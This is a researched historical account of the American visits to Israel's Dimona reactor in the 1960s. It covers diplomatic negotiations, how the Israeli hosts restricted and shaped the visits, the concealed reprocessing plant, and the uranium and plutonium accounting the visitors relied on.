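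On the same day, Kennedy met Peres in a White House corridor, apparently by arrangement with an adviser, and took him into the Oval Office. He asked about Israel's nuclear effort, and Peres replied that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region, "and certainly we will not be the first." Peres later said he had improvised the answer because he wanted neither to reveal a secret nor to tell an outright lie, though Ben-Gurion may already have used similar words with newspaper editors. Israel went on to use the formula for decades, which was useful because nobody had defined "introduce." Myer Feldman, the presidential adviser who was hosting Peres, understood him to have promised that Israel would do nothing in the nuclear field unless its neighbors did.

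American officials had already lowered their expectations for the visits. The AEC did not want to send its regular safeguards inspectors, because other countries might then suspect them of spying. Algie Wells, an AEC official, proposed sending other technical experts, but warned that they could not audit nuclear material as inspectors did and that their visits "would not provide assurance" that Israel was using none of it for military purposes.

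Ben-Gurion did not refuse the request outright, but wrote to Kennedy about a different matter, a declaration by Egypt, Syria and Iraq on 17 April calling for the liberation of Palestine. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly guarantee every border in the Middle East. In a second, nine-page letter, he compared Nasser, Egypt's president, to Hitler and asked for a defense treaty. One of his own senior diplomats advised him not to send it because it "looks sick". The archive's editors think he was explaining indirectly why he wanted the bomb.

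Kennedy persisted, writing in mid-May that American support for the country would be "seriously jeopardized" if his government could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. On 27 May Ben-Gurion agreed, in a letter held by the National Security Archive, to yearly visits "such as have already taken place". He wanted the first to wait until the reactor started up, around the end of the year, because until then there would be only construction to see.

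Rusk explained the technical reasons for both changes in instructions that accompanied Kennedy's next letter, dated 15 June and reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration*. He cited the need to see the structure before start-up and the way such a reactor uses fuel. An operator who wanted weapons-grade plutonium would replace the whole load about every six months, while one with peaceful aims would leave it in for about two years. At 26 megawatts, six months of continuous running gives about 4,700 megawatt-days, or about 470 per tonne for a ten-tonne load. Two years gives about 1,900 per tonne. With yearly visits, Israel could load fresh fuel after one team left and remove it before the next arrived.

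Even Kennedy's terms were weaker than international practice. According to a State Department memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil reactors, also required two inspections a year at a reactor of this size, but with "far more complete controls" than Israel would accept.

Ben-Gurion never received the June letter because he resigned on the day Barbour was due to deliver it. He cited only "personal reasons". Some Israeli leaders thought Kennedy's pressure was an important cause, but Yitzhak Navon, Ben-Gurion's senior aide, dismissed the idea.

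Barbour delivered almost the same letter to Eshkol on 5 July, less than ten days after Eshkol took office. The official text, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, asks for access to any related facilities, including a "plutonium separation plant", which Israel was building in secret. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls Kennedy's demands unprecedented, since the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no law or agreement. Yuval Ne'eman, a scientist who advised Eshkol, recalled that the prime minister's circle saw the letter as the start of a real crisis, according to Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Ben-Gurion and Dimona* (2019).

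Eshkol told Barbour that the threat surprised him and that the word of a sovereign state ought to be enough. He also asked whether the Americans expected to inspect India. He then raised a possibility that Ben-Gurion never had, asking how Washington would react if Israel proposed to consult it in advance about starting a weapons program "sometime in the distant future." Barbour said he had no idea.

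Eshkol did not reply in full until 19 August. He had spent hours with scientists and traveled to the reactor, and his advisers were divided. Peres thought that Israel owed no inspection to a country that had played no part in building Dimona, while Harman wanted to accept one for the sake of American friendship. Eshkol agreed to a visit in late 1963, before the reactor started. He said that a visit in mid-1964 could be discussed but did not commit to visits every six months. He also assured Kennedy that France controlled the fuel and would take it back after use, which implied that Israel had no need to reprocess it.

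George Ball, the under secretary of state, saw that Eshkol had not accepted the American schedule and advised Kennedy to answer as if he had. In his reply, Kennedy assumed agreement on "regular visits". A year later Robert Komer, the White House's Middle East expert, reminded a colleague that Eshkol had avoided a firm commitment but "we decided to act as if he had agreed". This preserved the arrangement but left the Americans with no written promise to cite when the visits came late.

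The reactor may also have started up earlier than the Israelis told the visitors. The Israeli commission's Hebrew website gives July 1963 as the start of operation, while the American reports give December. If the July date refers to the first chain reaction, the reactor had already started when Eshkol was promising a visit before start-up. But it may refer to an earlier stage of commissioning.

### Why Washington wanted to reassure Nasser

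Kennedy and Johnson wanted a finding that would settle their own doubts and that they could pass on. They feared that Nasser would bomb Dimona or seek nuclear weapons himself if he believed Israel was making them. In 1961 Ben-Gurion had let Kennedy use the results of the first visit as he wished, and Kennedy reminded him of this in a May 1963 letter held by the National Security Archive. But Eshkol asked Kennedy not to tell Nasser about future visits, and Kennedy agreed for the time being, according to the instructions sent with Kennedy's August letter in the Jewish Virtual Library.

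The argument resumed after the visit of January 1964. Eshkol said that uncertainty about Dimona would deter Nasser from attacking. Johnson answered that this benefit was "trivial" compared with the risk of driving Nasser to a desperate first strike. Komer gave Johnson the American view: "To appear to be going nuclear without really doing so is to invite trouble." Eshkol gave way during his visit to Washington in June 1964, but no message to Nasser about the findings has been found.

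The dispute shows that Eshkol needed the Americans to believe Dimona was peaceful and Nasser to suspect that it wasn't. A reassuring American report could ease Nasser's suspicion if it reached Cairo. The dispute also shows that the Americans had a use for a favorable report. The Jewish Virtual Library posting on 1964 and 1965 quotes the briefing for the January 1965 team, which said that the visit should put Washington in a position to "reassure the Arabs that Israel's nuclear activities are strictly peaceful." The scientists could still have reported unfavorable findings, but their superiors had already told them how a favorable report would be used.

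### The request to wait for the election

In late September 1964 the State Department told its embassy to arrange the next visit for October. Eshkol kept postponing the meeting. In mid-October he told Barbour "somewhat wearily" that there were too many troubles just then. A day or two later he bypassed the embassy and sent Johnson a message through Feldman, asking to put off the visit until after Israel's election in November 1965 because a leak would hurt him politically. He added, probably as a joke, that Dimona could not become a military project in so short a time.

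In practice this meant no visit before January 1966, two years after the last one. Analysts from the State Department, the CIA and the AEC called Eshkol's reason for the delay a "pretext" that looked "flimsy". They calculated that the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in those two years, enough for one or two test devices, and estimated that building a reprocessing plant would also take two years. Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, pointed out that Ben-Gurion had accepted a visit in 1961 and that Peres had taken part in the decision to allow more in 1963. He could not see how either man could attack Eshkol over the issue, and said that this inability to understand the request "heightens our security fears".

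Cohen and Burr conclude in the Jewish Virtual Library posting that the Americans were wrong and that Eshkol's motive was domestic politics. He was falling out with Ben-Gurion, who still had followers in the governing party, and the quarrel later became a complete break. The leak Eshkol feared came in March 1965, when the *New York Times* reported the January visit and a journalist loyal to Ben-Gurion wrote that Eshkol had given in to demands that Ben-Gurion had resisted. Harriman's argument, though fair, did not protect Eshkol from this attack. A writer who apparently favored Eshkol replied that two of the four visits so far had taken place under Ben-Gurion.

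The timing is also evidence against a technical ruse. The analysts feared that Israel would use the two years to start and finish a plant, but construction was already under way in 1963 and the January 1964 team had not found it. By early December Eshkol had dropped his request and agreed to a visit on 30 January 1965, when the builders had probably not finished. He would have held out longer if he had needed to keep visitors out for technical reasons.

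Eshkol still gained time from the compromise. Barbour thought Eshkol had not made his request lightly, and suggested asking for one early visit and then waiting until after the election for the next. Johnson agreed, and the next team did not reach Dimona until April 1966. In the fourteen months between the visits, if Péan's dates are right, Israel finished the plant and may have begun to run it. So the delay helped the weapons program, even though Eshkol probably asked for it to protect himself from Ben-Gurion.

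### The terms for January 1965

On 14 December 1964 the State Department sent Barbour its terms for the visit. The team was to have at least two full days, with access to the reactor and every other facility. It was to see the operating records, make independent measurements to check how much the reactor had produced since the last visit, and verify where any plutonium was and what Israel was using it for. Cohen and Burr compare these terms to those IAEA inspectors later required.

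Eshkol resigned the next day over his quarrel with Ben-Gurion, and officials in Washington worried that he would use the crisis to cancel the visit. They had a list of increasingly strong pressures ready in case he did. He soon formed a new government, and on 4 January Barbour presented the terms to him.

Eshkol rejected them at once. He said they would turn the visit into an "inspection" and raise questions "of prejudice to Israeli sovereignty". He insisted that the Americans come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", on the same basis as before. He offered them Friday noon to Saturday evening instead of two full days. The State Department accepted his timetable and replied that it did not matter what the visit was called as long as the team had complete access to the site and the relevant reports.

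The word "visit" mattered, because guests depend on their hosts for what they see and how long they stay. Before the team left for Israel, its members were told that Israel had agreed to whatever time they needed and that they should stay on if necessary. When they arrived, the Israelis withdrew the offer of Friday afternoon, saying it was difficult to warn the staff, and would not let the visit run into Saturday evening.

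| American request | Israel's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A visit in early summer 1963, before start-up | Late 1963 | 18 January 1964, after start-up |
| A second visit in June 1964 | Open to discussion | 30 January 1965 |
| Visits every six months after that | Yearly (Ben-Gurion); no commitment (Eshkol) | Next visits in April 1966 and April 1967 |
| Two full days in January 1965 | Friday noon to Saturday evening | One day, about 10½ hours |
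| Access to every facility | Same basis as earlier visits | No team saw the underground plant |
| Operating records | Same basis as earlier visits | Israel withheld records on the flow of uranium |
| Independent measurements | Same basis as earlier visits | Israel still refused sampling in 1967 |
| Permission to reassure Nasser | Refused until June 1964 | Eshkol agreed; no message has come to light |

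### Israel's reasons for limiting access

Israeli leaders most often cited sovereignty as their reason, and it had a good legal basis, because Israel had no treaty obligation to admit American inspectors to a reactor that the United States had not supplied. In January 1961 Ben-Gurion said that he would not accept international inspection "until all reactors are treated as equals", and he objected particularly to Russian inspectors. Sovereignty explains why Israel refused the word "inspection", but not why it limited the visits to one day, since it could have invited the Americans for longer without giving up any sovereignty.

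Ben-Gurion attributed the original secrecy to the Arab boycott. He told Reid in December 1960 that the companies working on Dimona did not want their part in it known, because Arab countries refused to trade with firms that did business with Israel. His explanation had some merit, since Norwegian officials had also asked for secrecy about their heavy water, partly to protect their business in the Middle East. Reid suggested assuring Israel that inspectors would not learn the names of the foreign firms. Since the suppliers, who included Saint-Gobain, could be kept secret this way, the boycott was a poor reason to hide the buildings.

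Ben-Gurion wanted to keep Nasser guessing, and in May 1963 he also asked whether the Americans would inspect Egyptian sites twice a year as well. Barbour answered that there was nothing there to see. Ben-Gurion said he disagreed with the American assessment, but in his letter of 27 May he dropped the demand for parallel visits.

These reasons were hard to dismiss because each was at least partly true. Israeli officials who didn't know about the underground plant could defend the restrictions sincerely, and those who did know could give the same answers. Eighteen days after promising Kennedy a visit, Eshkol, who knew about the plant, told his ministers that he feared discovery.

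## The visitors' reports on what they were shown and told

Israel limited each American visit to Dimona to one day, and the visitors' trip reports describe how their hosts filled it. The two fullest reports are by the U.S. Inspection Team (1964) and the team of January 1965, whose report Brown (1965) forwarded to Congress. Any statement in them that Dimona has no reprocessing plant shows only what the deceived visitors saw and believed.

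### How the hosts ran the visits

According to Staebler and Croach, an Israeli scientist and Moshe Gilboa, who worked in the defense ministry's public relations department, met the visitors as they left the plane in 1961 and took them to a private room. Gilboa booked their rooms in his own name at a resort hotel outside Tel Aviv and went everywhere with them. He was also the escort in 1962, 1964 and 1965, and another man from the ministry replaced him in 1966. A civilian research center had no obvious need for defense ministry escorts, but the Israelis had told the first team that the ministry's staff were helping to build it.

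The ground rules hardly changed after 1961. The hosts answered questions, but they handed out no papers and allowed no photographs. Manes Pratt, the site's founding director, at first thought pictures would be all right, but after checking with his security officer he apologized and said he had not been allowed to take any himself. In 1964 he would not supply a copy of the site map, but nobody objected when one of the visitors carefully copied it off the wall. An Israeli official laughed and told the American how far the map's north was from true north.

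The hosts also controlled whom the visitors could talk to. In 1964 they arranged a dinner with physicists from the Weizmann Institute, Israel's leading scientific research center, but told the physicists only that the guests were a scientific delegation. They asked the Americans to discuss Dimona only with the staff there. These restrictions protected the secrecy of the visit, which both governments wanted, but also kept the team from testing the official account on well-informed outsiders. The Americans were just as discreet, and told Robert Webber, the science attaché at their embassy, about the day in whispers in a corner of a hotel room.

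About eight people toured the site together: three Americans, Pratt, the prime minister's scientific adviser, the escort, the site's coordinator and its public relations man. The scientists in each building joined them. The U.S. Inspection Team found the group unwieldy in narrow corridors, but thought a lone inspector would have been worse off because the escorts would have dominated him. Three Americans could ask different people the same question without seeming rude.

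That method worked at least once. J. Lavi, the member of Pratt's staff who ran the uranium metal plant, said that a pilot plant in Haifa had opened in 1958 and could produce three tons of uranium a year. This implied a stock of about 15 tons that nobody had mentioned. Pratt became agitated and quickly joined the Americans in cross-examining Lavi, who eventually settled on about three tons in all. The Americans noted that they got a firm figure for the uranium in process only after the Israelis had a chance to confer. Lavi had probably confused capacity with output, since the manager in Haifa told the team the next day that his plant had made about one ton.

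The 1964 visit lasted until after dark, and the team used flashlights to examine the fuel fabrication building, which had no electricity yet. Three or four dozen staff had come in for the day. Even so, the visitors did not enter about ten warehouses and garages, the medical center, the laundry, the service building or the hostel. They saw no attempt to interfere with their visit.

In their closing comments, the team wrote that even with two full days, nobody should assume that three visitors without police powers could detect "skillfully concealed facilities". They considered sending two teams at once, but worried that the hosts could play one against the other. They also suggested visiting on two successive Saturdays and leaving the country in between, so that the team could talk freely and avoid the dinners. Little of this caution reached the U.S. Intelligence Board, the agencies' coordinating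 committee. The AEC's memorandum to the board, quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library posting, said the team believed it had inspected "all significant facilities" at the site.

### Saturday, 30 January 1965

The next team landed on Wednesday 27 January 1965 and asked to begin at Dimona on Friday afternoon. Gilboa doubted he could get approval, because too many people would still be at work. On Thursday evening Igal Talmi, a physicist Eshkol had named as his representative, said that going on Friday would mean telling many more people the purpose of the visit.

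His explanation is believable, since Israel was hiding the visits from its own public. But visiting on a Saturday also helped the deception. Most employees were at home for the Sabbath, so the Americans met only people whom the hosts had asked to come in, and could not see how many workers went into each building on an ordinary day. The underground plant was probably still under construction, and it would have been hard to explain why many builders were entering a block with a few offices.

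At the hotel in Beersheba on Friday, Talmi took a phone call warning him that Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who had advised Kennedy, was staying there with two newspaper reporters. He seemed relieved to hear that none of the team knew Kissinger, and phoned back to say so. That evening the two sides agreed to start before 09:00, the arrival time on the Israeli schedule.

The team left the hotel at about 06:15 and reached the site shortly after 07:30. The public relations man met them and told them they could not take photographs. Two of the Americans were openly wearing cameras, which went into the trunk of the car. The hosts then gave them a typed schedule in English, marked secret and dated two days earlier.

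The schedule left out two plants, one that made uranium metal and one that made the metal into fuel, and allowed an hour and a half for lunch. The Americans had both plants put back and cut lunch to half an hour. If the schedule had a hidden purpose, it was more likely to use up time than to keep the Americans out of those two plants. Neither plant was involved in reprocessing, the metal plant was partly shut down, the fuel plant was on standby, and the hosts accepted the change.

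The report gives no times for the middle of the day, but it describes eleven separate facilities. Excluding lunch, the team had about ten hours for them, or less than an hour each including the walks between them. The Americans went quickly through the service building and the laundry. In the basement of the medical center they saw a command post, where a panel of lights showed alarms from the site's buildings. The master records of radioactive material, with headings in Hebrew, were there too, and the team checked a few entries. Once the underground plant was running, its alarms would also have had to reach someone, but nobody has explained whether they went to this panel or another.

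At the metal plant, the Americans noted that Pratt spoke in English when he asked Lavi to consider making some uranium oxide for an experiment. He may have used English out of politeness, or because he wanted them to hear him planning research.

Pratt also said he had no more uranium concentrate to process. One of the Americans replied that a trade journal had reported that Israel had ordered some eighty tons from abroad. Pratt and Talmi both denied knowing about it. Talmi contacted the foreign ministry and reported at lunch that the question was outside the scope of the visit, without denying that the order existed.

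Many of the scientists had prepared long talks about their projects. When Talmi made clear that the visit should not continue into the evening, the Americans had to cut the talks short, "sometimes rather rudely" by their own account. The long talks may have been intended to use up inspection time, but scientists at a remote desert site might well have talked at length about their work without being told to.

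The visit ended at about 18:00. A helicopter took the team to Beersheba for a short meeting at Pratt's home and then to Tel Aviv. Late that night they discussed the results with Webber in his car. On Sunday morning he told them that Ambassador Barbour would ask for more time at Dimona if they thought it essential to see other buildings. They flew home that evening without going back, so their own judgment, as well as Israel's rules, limited what they saw.

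*How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) describes the restrictions of 1965 as more severe than those of the year before, because the hosts would not let the team stay into the evening. The difference in hours was small, and it mattered less than the added equipment the team now had to examine.

The 1965 team did not enter the analytical wings of the two laboratory buildings, the ventilation wing of the laboratory for radioactive work or the cell intended for the reprocessing pilot plant. It saw three of the four plutonium rooms, but not the one with equipment for turning plutonium compounds into metal, a step in making a bomb core. In 1966 the only equipment the next team reported in that wing was a small sealed system that made buttons of 20 to 25 grams. The 1965 report had recommended that the next team look at the workshops, which no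 team had yet seen.

For two days the Americans pretended to have a casual interest in the geology of the Negev so that they could ask about a crater whose cliffs were visible from the site. Webber knew that someone had drilled there, but nobody could say whether this was for construction or a survey. The Israelis showed no sensitivity about the crater, which lay outside the site's fence. The team had thus considered the possibility of a hidden installation in the desert nearby, but the real one was inside the fence.

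### A training center, then a center in trouble

Pratt gave the first visitors a full account of why Dimona existed. He said that he, Bergmann and Israel Dostrovsky had served on a committee that planned Israel's nuclear program. They had studied a power station with two 70-megawatt reactors but found it too expensive, and decided that a research reactor would give Israeli engineers experience of nearly all the same problems. He said they chose natural uranium because Israel hoped to produce its own, which was why it also had plants to refine uranium and make fuel.

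The account was effective because it gave a civilian reason for almost every building. A country that wants independence in nuclear power needs much of the same equipment as one that wants plutonium for bombs. In 1964 the hosts also said they hoped to open the site within about a year, when the foreign contractors had finished. They had built a hostel for forty people and spoke of training students from the new African states.

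A year later, the Americans visited the phosphate mines at Oron and found no sign of the uranium plant that their hosts had described in 1964 as a firm decision. When they asked why, Talmi and Gilboa blamed a joint American-Israeli study of desalination. The two men advised the team to ask Pratt about it at dinner, warning that he was "bitter" and "outspoken".

Johnson had proposed the desalination project to Eshkol in June 1964. The United States would help Israel obtain a large reactor to generate power and make fresh water from the sea. Some Israeli officials, allegedly including Eshkol, expected to pay half price or less for it. The reactor would run on slightly enriched uranium, so a center built around natural uranium had apparently lost its purpose.

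Pratt was as bitter as predicted. The national water company had taken over the project and shut him out of it, though he had represented Israel at international meetings on the subject. The Israeli government was supposed to pass on an American invitation to him, but he had never received it. He had no approved research program and thought he might have to close the reactor for lack of money. Scientists' wives disliked living in the desert, he said, and only interesting research would keep their husbands there. One of his physicists confirmed parts of this at lunch. Bergmann had offered his resignation, but the government had not accepted it.

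This account explained the idle plants and the lack of experiments planned for an expensive new reactor, which might otherwise have worried the team. It also traced Dimona's troubles to an American offer, which made them easy for Americans to believe. Cohen and Burr conclude that the slowdown was "real enough" but that its purpose was to support the cover story. They add that the desalination plan failed largely because Israel cared much more about Dimona as a security project than about nuclear energy. If so, Pratt's explanation for his troubles was misleading, even if he believed it.

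One way to tell whether a crisis was staged is to look at what happened after the visitors left, since a real one would affect budgets, careers and machinery for months. The Atomic Energy Commission's report on the April 1966 visit can be used to check several of the claims.

| Told to the team in January 1965 | Found or told in April 1966 |
|---|---|
| The metal plant would close in mid-March, with no date for reopening | It ran until November 1965; by April it had sand on the floor and rusting equipment |
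| No more concentrate was available | Another 10.4 tonnes had reached Dimona from France in March 1965 |
| Israel had not discussed a second load of fuel with France | France had supplied 678 more fuel slugs in March 1965, about four-fifths of a load |
| The fuel plant would stay on standby for at least a year | It had made more fuel and was running at about a tenth of capacity |
| Research money was in doubt and the reactor might close | The new budget included perhaps $5 million for research, and Weizmann scientists were using the site |
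| Bergmann had offered to resign | His resignation would take effect in June 1966 |
| Pratt was bitter | Joseph Tulipman had replaced him in January 1966 |

The claims about fuel were the least accurate. Pratt's forecast for the metal plant was wrong within two months, and so was the impression that no French fuel was coming. The 1966 team thought the concentrate had probably arrived with an earlier batch and been stored elsewhere. If so, it was already in Israel when Pratt said he had none. He may not have known, since he told the Americans that the atomic energy commission handled purchases. But his statement that no discussion of a second load had taken place is harder to excuse, because the hosts had told the 1964 team that they were discussing one with France.

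The personal troubles look genuine, since a government is unlikely to replace the director of its most important secret project to support a story told to three foreigners. The Israelis said that Pratt had to be replaced because many of his scientists had left or threatened to leave. That supports his remarks about morale, though not his claim that American desalination plans were the cause. The rust also suggests that the metal plant really was idle by the second visit.

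Some of the idleness may have been real, and it may have freed staff for the underground plant, which Israel was then completing and which needed trained operators. The metal plant normally employed 40 to 45 people but had five in January 1965, and the fuel plant had gone from about 40 to ten. Pratt said that he would keep the fuel plant's technicians and use them elsewhere on the site. Nothing in the trip reports shows that they went to the underground plant, but Israeli staff lists for 1965 would show whether they did. Internal Israeli budget papers would also show whether the government had cut Dimona's money or only moved it. Without these records, the most likely explanation is that there was a real quarrel and a real pause at some plants, and that the hosts exaggerated the pause's length and extent.

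### The cell for the pilot plant

The most important question was where Israel would reprocess its fuel, and the hosts had an answer ready. Their 1961 site plan openly marked a pilot plant beside the decontamination and filtration areas. They told Staebler and Croach that a country with nuclear power stations could not keep shipping used fuel over long distances, and that they wanted some plutonium to test as reactor fuel.

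By January 1964 the Israelis had put the plant off indefinitely. They said that costs at Dimona had risen by about a fifth, and that France had supplied 150 grams of plutonium for research, so they no longer needed to make their own. They showed the team the concrete cell built for the plant, a space behind steel doors some 15 feet high. Boxes and crates filled it as far as the visitors could see, so the team learned little about what was behind them.

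In another laboratory, the same team met a scientist who was demonstrating small equipment for separation chemistry without radioactive material. He seemed surprised when the Americans asked what he would do with a large empty area, about 50 feet square, now that the pilot plant had been canceled. They concluded that few people at the site knew of the decision. He may have missed a recent announcement, or the hosts may have made up the cancellation and failed to brief him. Either way, his work would have been useful for the underground plant.

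In 1965 the team visited the building but not the cell, which the hosts said they were using to store filters. Pratt doubted that anyone would ever build the pilot plant. A team first entered the cell in 1966. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report, the room was about 20 feet by 40, and perhaps 18 feet high, and held air filters and other supplies. The team judged it too small for shielded cells "of any consequence".

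This judgment was correct, but it did not settle whether Dimona could reprocess its fuel. Between 1964 and 1966 the Americans went from looking at crates to inspecting a storeroom, and they still found no sign that it could. The abandoned plant gave them a place to look, a history to check and a sensible reason for finding nothing. A flat denial that Israel had ever thought about reprocessing would have been much less convincing. The record does not show whether the Israelis planned this from the start or took advantage of a real change of mind.

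The small cell that the 1966 team inspected may have been above the real plant. It was in the building that filtered the site's air, right beside the reactor, and descriptions of Machon 2 from Vanunu's time mention an air filtration plant above ground. The match is uncertain because the visitors also described a decontamination area with heavy cranes, which does not appear in the later accounts of Machon 2.

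### Random rooms and French technicians

The April 1966 visit was more thorough than the one in 1965. The team went to the workshops and main stores, looked into three small sheds and chose rooms at random. It reported seeing almost every building on the site, including all those it had asked to see. It also wrote that the Israelis had given it complete access and answered every question "frankly and without hesitation".

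Choosing rooms at random could not have led the visitors to the plant, however many they chose, because they could choose only among doors they knew about. The method can find something hidden in an ordinary room, since the hosts can't clear every room in advance, but the plant was on levels missing from the map, behind an entrance that looked like a wall or a storeroom. To find it, the team would have had to check whether the buildings were larger than they appeared, for example by comparing the floors with construction drawings.

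The team considered deception possible but unlikely, and listed reservations in case that judgment was wrong. There might be another reactor or chemical plant elsewhere in Israel, and the team could not find out what had happened to the uranium from Argentina. It therefore advised the intelligence agencies to watch the whole country. All of this was reasonable, but it sent the search away from Dimona.

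The team also counted the French technicians as a safeguard, because it thought their close knowledge of the site would make it harder for Israel to divert uranium or depart from what the visitors had seen. It put their number at about 25 at the time of the 1965 visit, but the 1965 report itself lists about 40 foreigners, 18 of them at the reactor. The last of them had left by the end of that year.

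The reasoning would have been sound if the French had been neutral. But a French company was building the hidden plant, so some French workers on the site were helping to build what the Americans hoped they would prevent. Others may have known only about the reactor. None of them had a duty to report to Washington. The last departure came close to the time when the French are said to have handed over the plant, but the team did not consider the date significant.

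Each team judged Israel's intentions mainly by equipment. The 1964 visitors reasoned that Israel would need two or three years to make a bomb after deciding to, because it would first have to build a separation plant. The 1965 team saw no near-term possibility of a weapons program for the same reason, although it had been better warned than the 1964 team. Cohen and Burr write that officials had raised the possibility of concealment at a meeting in Washington before the trip, and had told the team of reports that Israel had secretly expanded the site. Yet the team's full report does not discuss whether the hosts might have hidden anything. The team did write that Israel could fit a small plant into an existing building within perhaps two years. This was close to the truth, but Israel had already begun the work.

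The 1967 team was more certain still. The Atomic Energy Commission's preliminary report says that its members found no "discernible evidence" for even suspecting a weapons purpose. The hosts' account no longer had the gloom of 1965. They said that fifteen of Dimona's scientists lectured at the new university in Beersheba and that 26 students from a local technical school were training at the site, and they talked of letting scientists from all over Israel use a new accelerator. Cohen and Burr write that the team accepted these claims at face value. The claims may well have been true, but they did not rule out plutonium extraction beneath one of the site's buildings.

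Following a better lead, the Americans also asked whether a French firm, Saint-Gobain, was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel. Tulipman and Amos de-Shalit, the physicist who represented the prime minister, said that no French firm was doing so. If the plant was already running, as the French accounts indicate, this was literally true because the design work was over. The team did not record asking whether the company had already built one. The team also asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material, but de-Shalit refused after consulting someone else.

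Much less information is available on the visits at either end of the main series. The visitors on the hurried 1962 tour apparently saw a model of the reactor, but the hosts told the 1964 team that the model was no longer available. Earlier teams had worked under rules similar to those that frustrated the July 1969 team, and had called the result satisfactory.

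## The physical checks and why they found nothing

The American visitors to Dimona counted uranium, read the operating records, looked into the fuel storage pond and examined the waste plant and the laboratories. They could not bring instruments or take samples, so they worked by eye and by hand and calculated the rest. Most of their calculations were right, but the calculations covered only the uranium and reactor running time that the Israelis had declared.

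### The uranium balance

The January 1965 team checked the site's master log against what different staff members said and what it saw. France had supplied 1,200 fuel slugs, short metal-clad rods of uranium that the operators joined in fives to make fuel elements. Another ten tonnes of uranium had come from foreign concentrate and three from the pilot plant in Haifa. The report that Brown forwarded lists about 25 tonnes of uranium received and 24.3 tonnes found. Many entries were estimates, so the gap was no cause for alarm. The team had rounded the weight of a slug up to ten kilograms, which is why its estimate of the reactor's load was 8.35 tonnes and the next team's was 7.81.

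By April 1966 France had sent more slugs and concentrate, and the 40.98 tonnes found almost matched the 40.96 tonnes received. The visitors counted some of the metal and gave it a "lift" test, which presumably meant picking up pieces to feel their weight. Uranium is more than twice as dense as steel, so a steel dummy would have felt far too light.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The list in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1966 report includes 1.48 tonnes of waste and 1.15 tonnes of "losses", neither of which the team saw, and 7.81 tonnes in the reactor, which it could not inspect. The comments beside the entries also seem to mark the 8.4 tonnes of spare slugs in the reactor building as "not observed". If so, the team saw only a little over half of the uranium it listed and took the rest from the records.

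The balance still ruled out a large diversion from the declared stock. Even if the Israelis had irradiated all of the "losses" and sent them to the underground plant, they would have gained only about 0.6 kilograms of plutonium, at half a gram per kilogram of fuel. But a balance covers only declared material. If the Israelis kept a second stock of uranium out of the log, it would be missing from both columns and the totals would still agree.

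### The Argentine yellowcake

Israel did have a second stock of uranium. In September 1964 the US Embassy in Argentina confirmed in *Israeli Purchase of Argentine Uranium* that Argentina had approved the sale of 100 tons of yellowcake to Israel over three years from January 1963. Another American report put the agreed amount at 80 tons or more. The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013) traces the deal through American and British files. Argentina asked for a general promise of peaceful use but no reports or inspections. It had also sold six tons to German firms in 1960 and ten tons to Israel in 1962, and an official of its atomic commission later said that all of this uranium had gone to Israel. By June 1965 a British diplomat had put Israel's total purchases at 190 tons. The visitors' uranium balance listed only deliveries from France and Haifa.

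Pure uranium oxide, the main ingredient of yellowcake, is about 85 percent uranium by weight. At that purity, 80 to 100 tons would contain 68 to 85 tons of uranium, enough for eight to ten loads of 8.35 tonnes. If the concentrate were only 70 percent uranium, the lower figure would be about seven. Israel's 1964 ratio of two tons of concentrate to one of metal gives fewer loads, but it applied to an impure magnesium compound, while the American report on the Argentine sale specified uranium oxide.

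The Argentine uranium could have yielded roughly 27 to 42 kilograms of plutonium if lightly irradiated, at 0.4 to 0.5 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production* allows about five kilograms for each bomb, including processing losses, so this would have been enough for five to eight bombs. Jacob Koop, a Canadian intelligence analyst, estimated in 1964 that Israel would need 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year for a steady supply of weapons-grade plutonium. On his figures, the purchase would last three to five years.

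The visitors asked about the uranium more than once. In 1966 Tulipman behaved as though he had never heard of it, and the team was convinced that it had not reached Dimona. That June, Barbour asked the foreign minister, Abba Eban, where it was, and Eban promised to inquire. Moshe Bitan, a foreign ministry official, suggested that the technicians might not know, because such information was for "higher officials". No later answer has turned up in the files. Burr and Cohen, who edited the National Security Archive collection, think it unlikely that Dimona's director knew so little about an important supply of uranium. The 1967 team asked again and heard the same denial. It believed the Israelis, but noted that it could not rule out new deliveries without opening every container in the plant, which it had no time to do.

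The 1966 team warned that Israel could run the Argentine uranium through the reactor between visits without detection, as long as the declared use of the reactor stayed low. The Israelis would first have had to turn the concentrate into fuel, but they had the capacity. A status board that the 1965 team saw in the metal plant showed 25 ingots a month at 80 kilograms each, or two tonnes. At that rate, the plant would have produced about 16 tonnes between the French delivery of March 1965 and the shutdown in November, and the Israelis declared 12. The 1965 team thought the plant could process 90 to 100 tonnes a year on three shifts. Nothing in the visit reports shows that it ever processed Argentine uranium, but the rust that the visitors saw in April 1966 was no evidence of what the plant had done the previous summer.

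### How much the reactor had run

The 1965 team estimated that Dimona could make eight to nine kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran at 26 megawatts for 85 percent of the time. That is about 8,070 megawatt-days a year (26 × 365 × 0.85), so the team was assuming slightly more than a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) supports the estimate with a computer model of the reactor, which gives 0.98 grams per megawatt-day for the original fuel. The table uses this rate.

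| Running time | Megawatt-days | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, from start-up to late January 1965 | About 1,650 | 1.6 kg |
| Declared, from then to 29 March 1966 | About 1,730 | 1.7 kg |
| Declared, 1 March 1965 to 1 March 1966 only | 739 | 0.7 kg |
| One year at 26 megawatts, 85 percent of the time | 8,070 | 7.9 kg |
| One year at 39 megawatts, 270 full days | 10,530 | 10.3 kg |

The 739 megawatt-days were 7.8 percent of what the reactor could have produced in a year. The operators said they had run it at only two to eight megawatts, for tests and training, and had lost much of the time to repairs and alterations.

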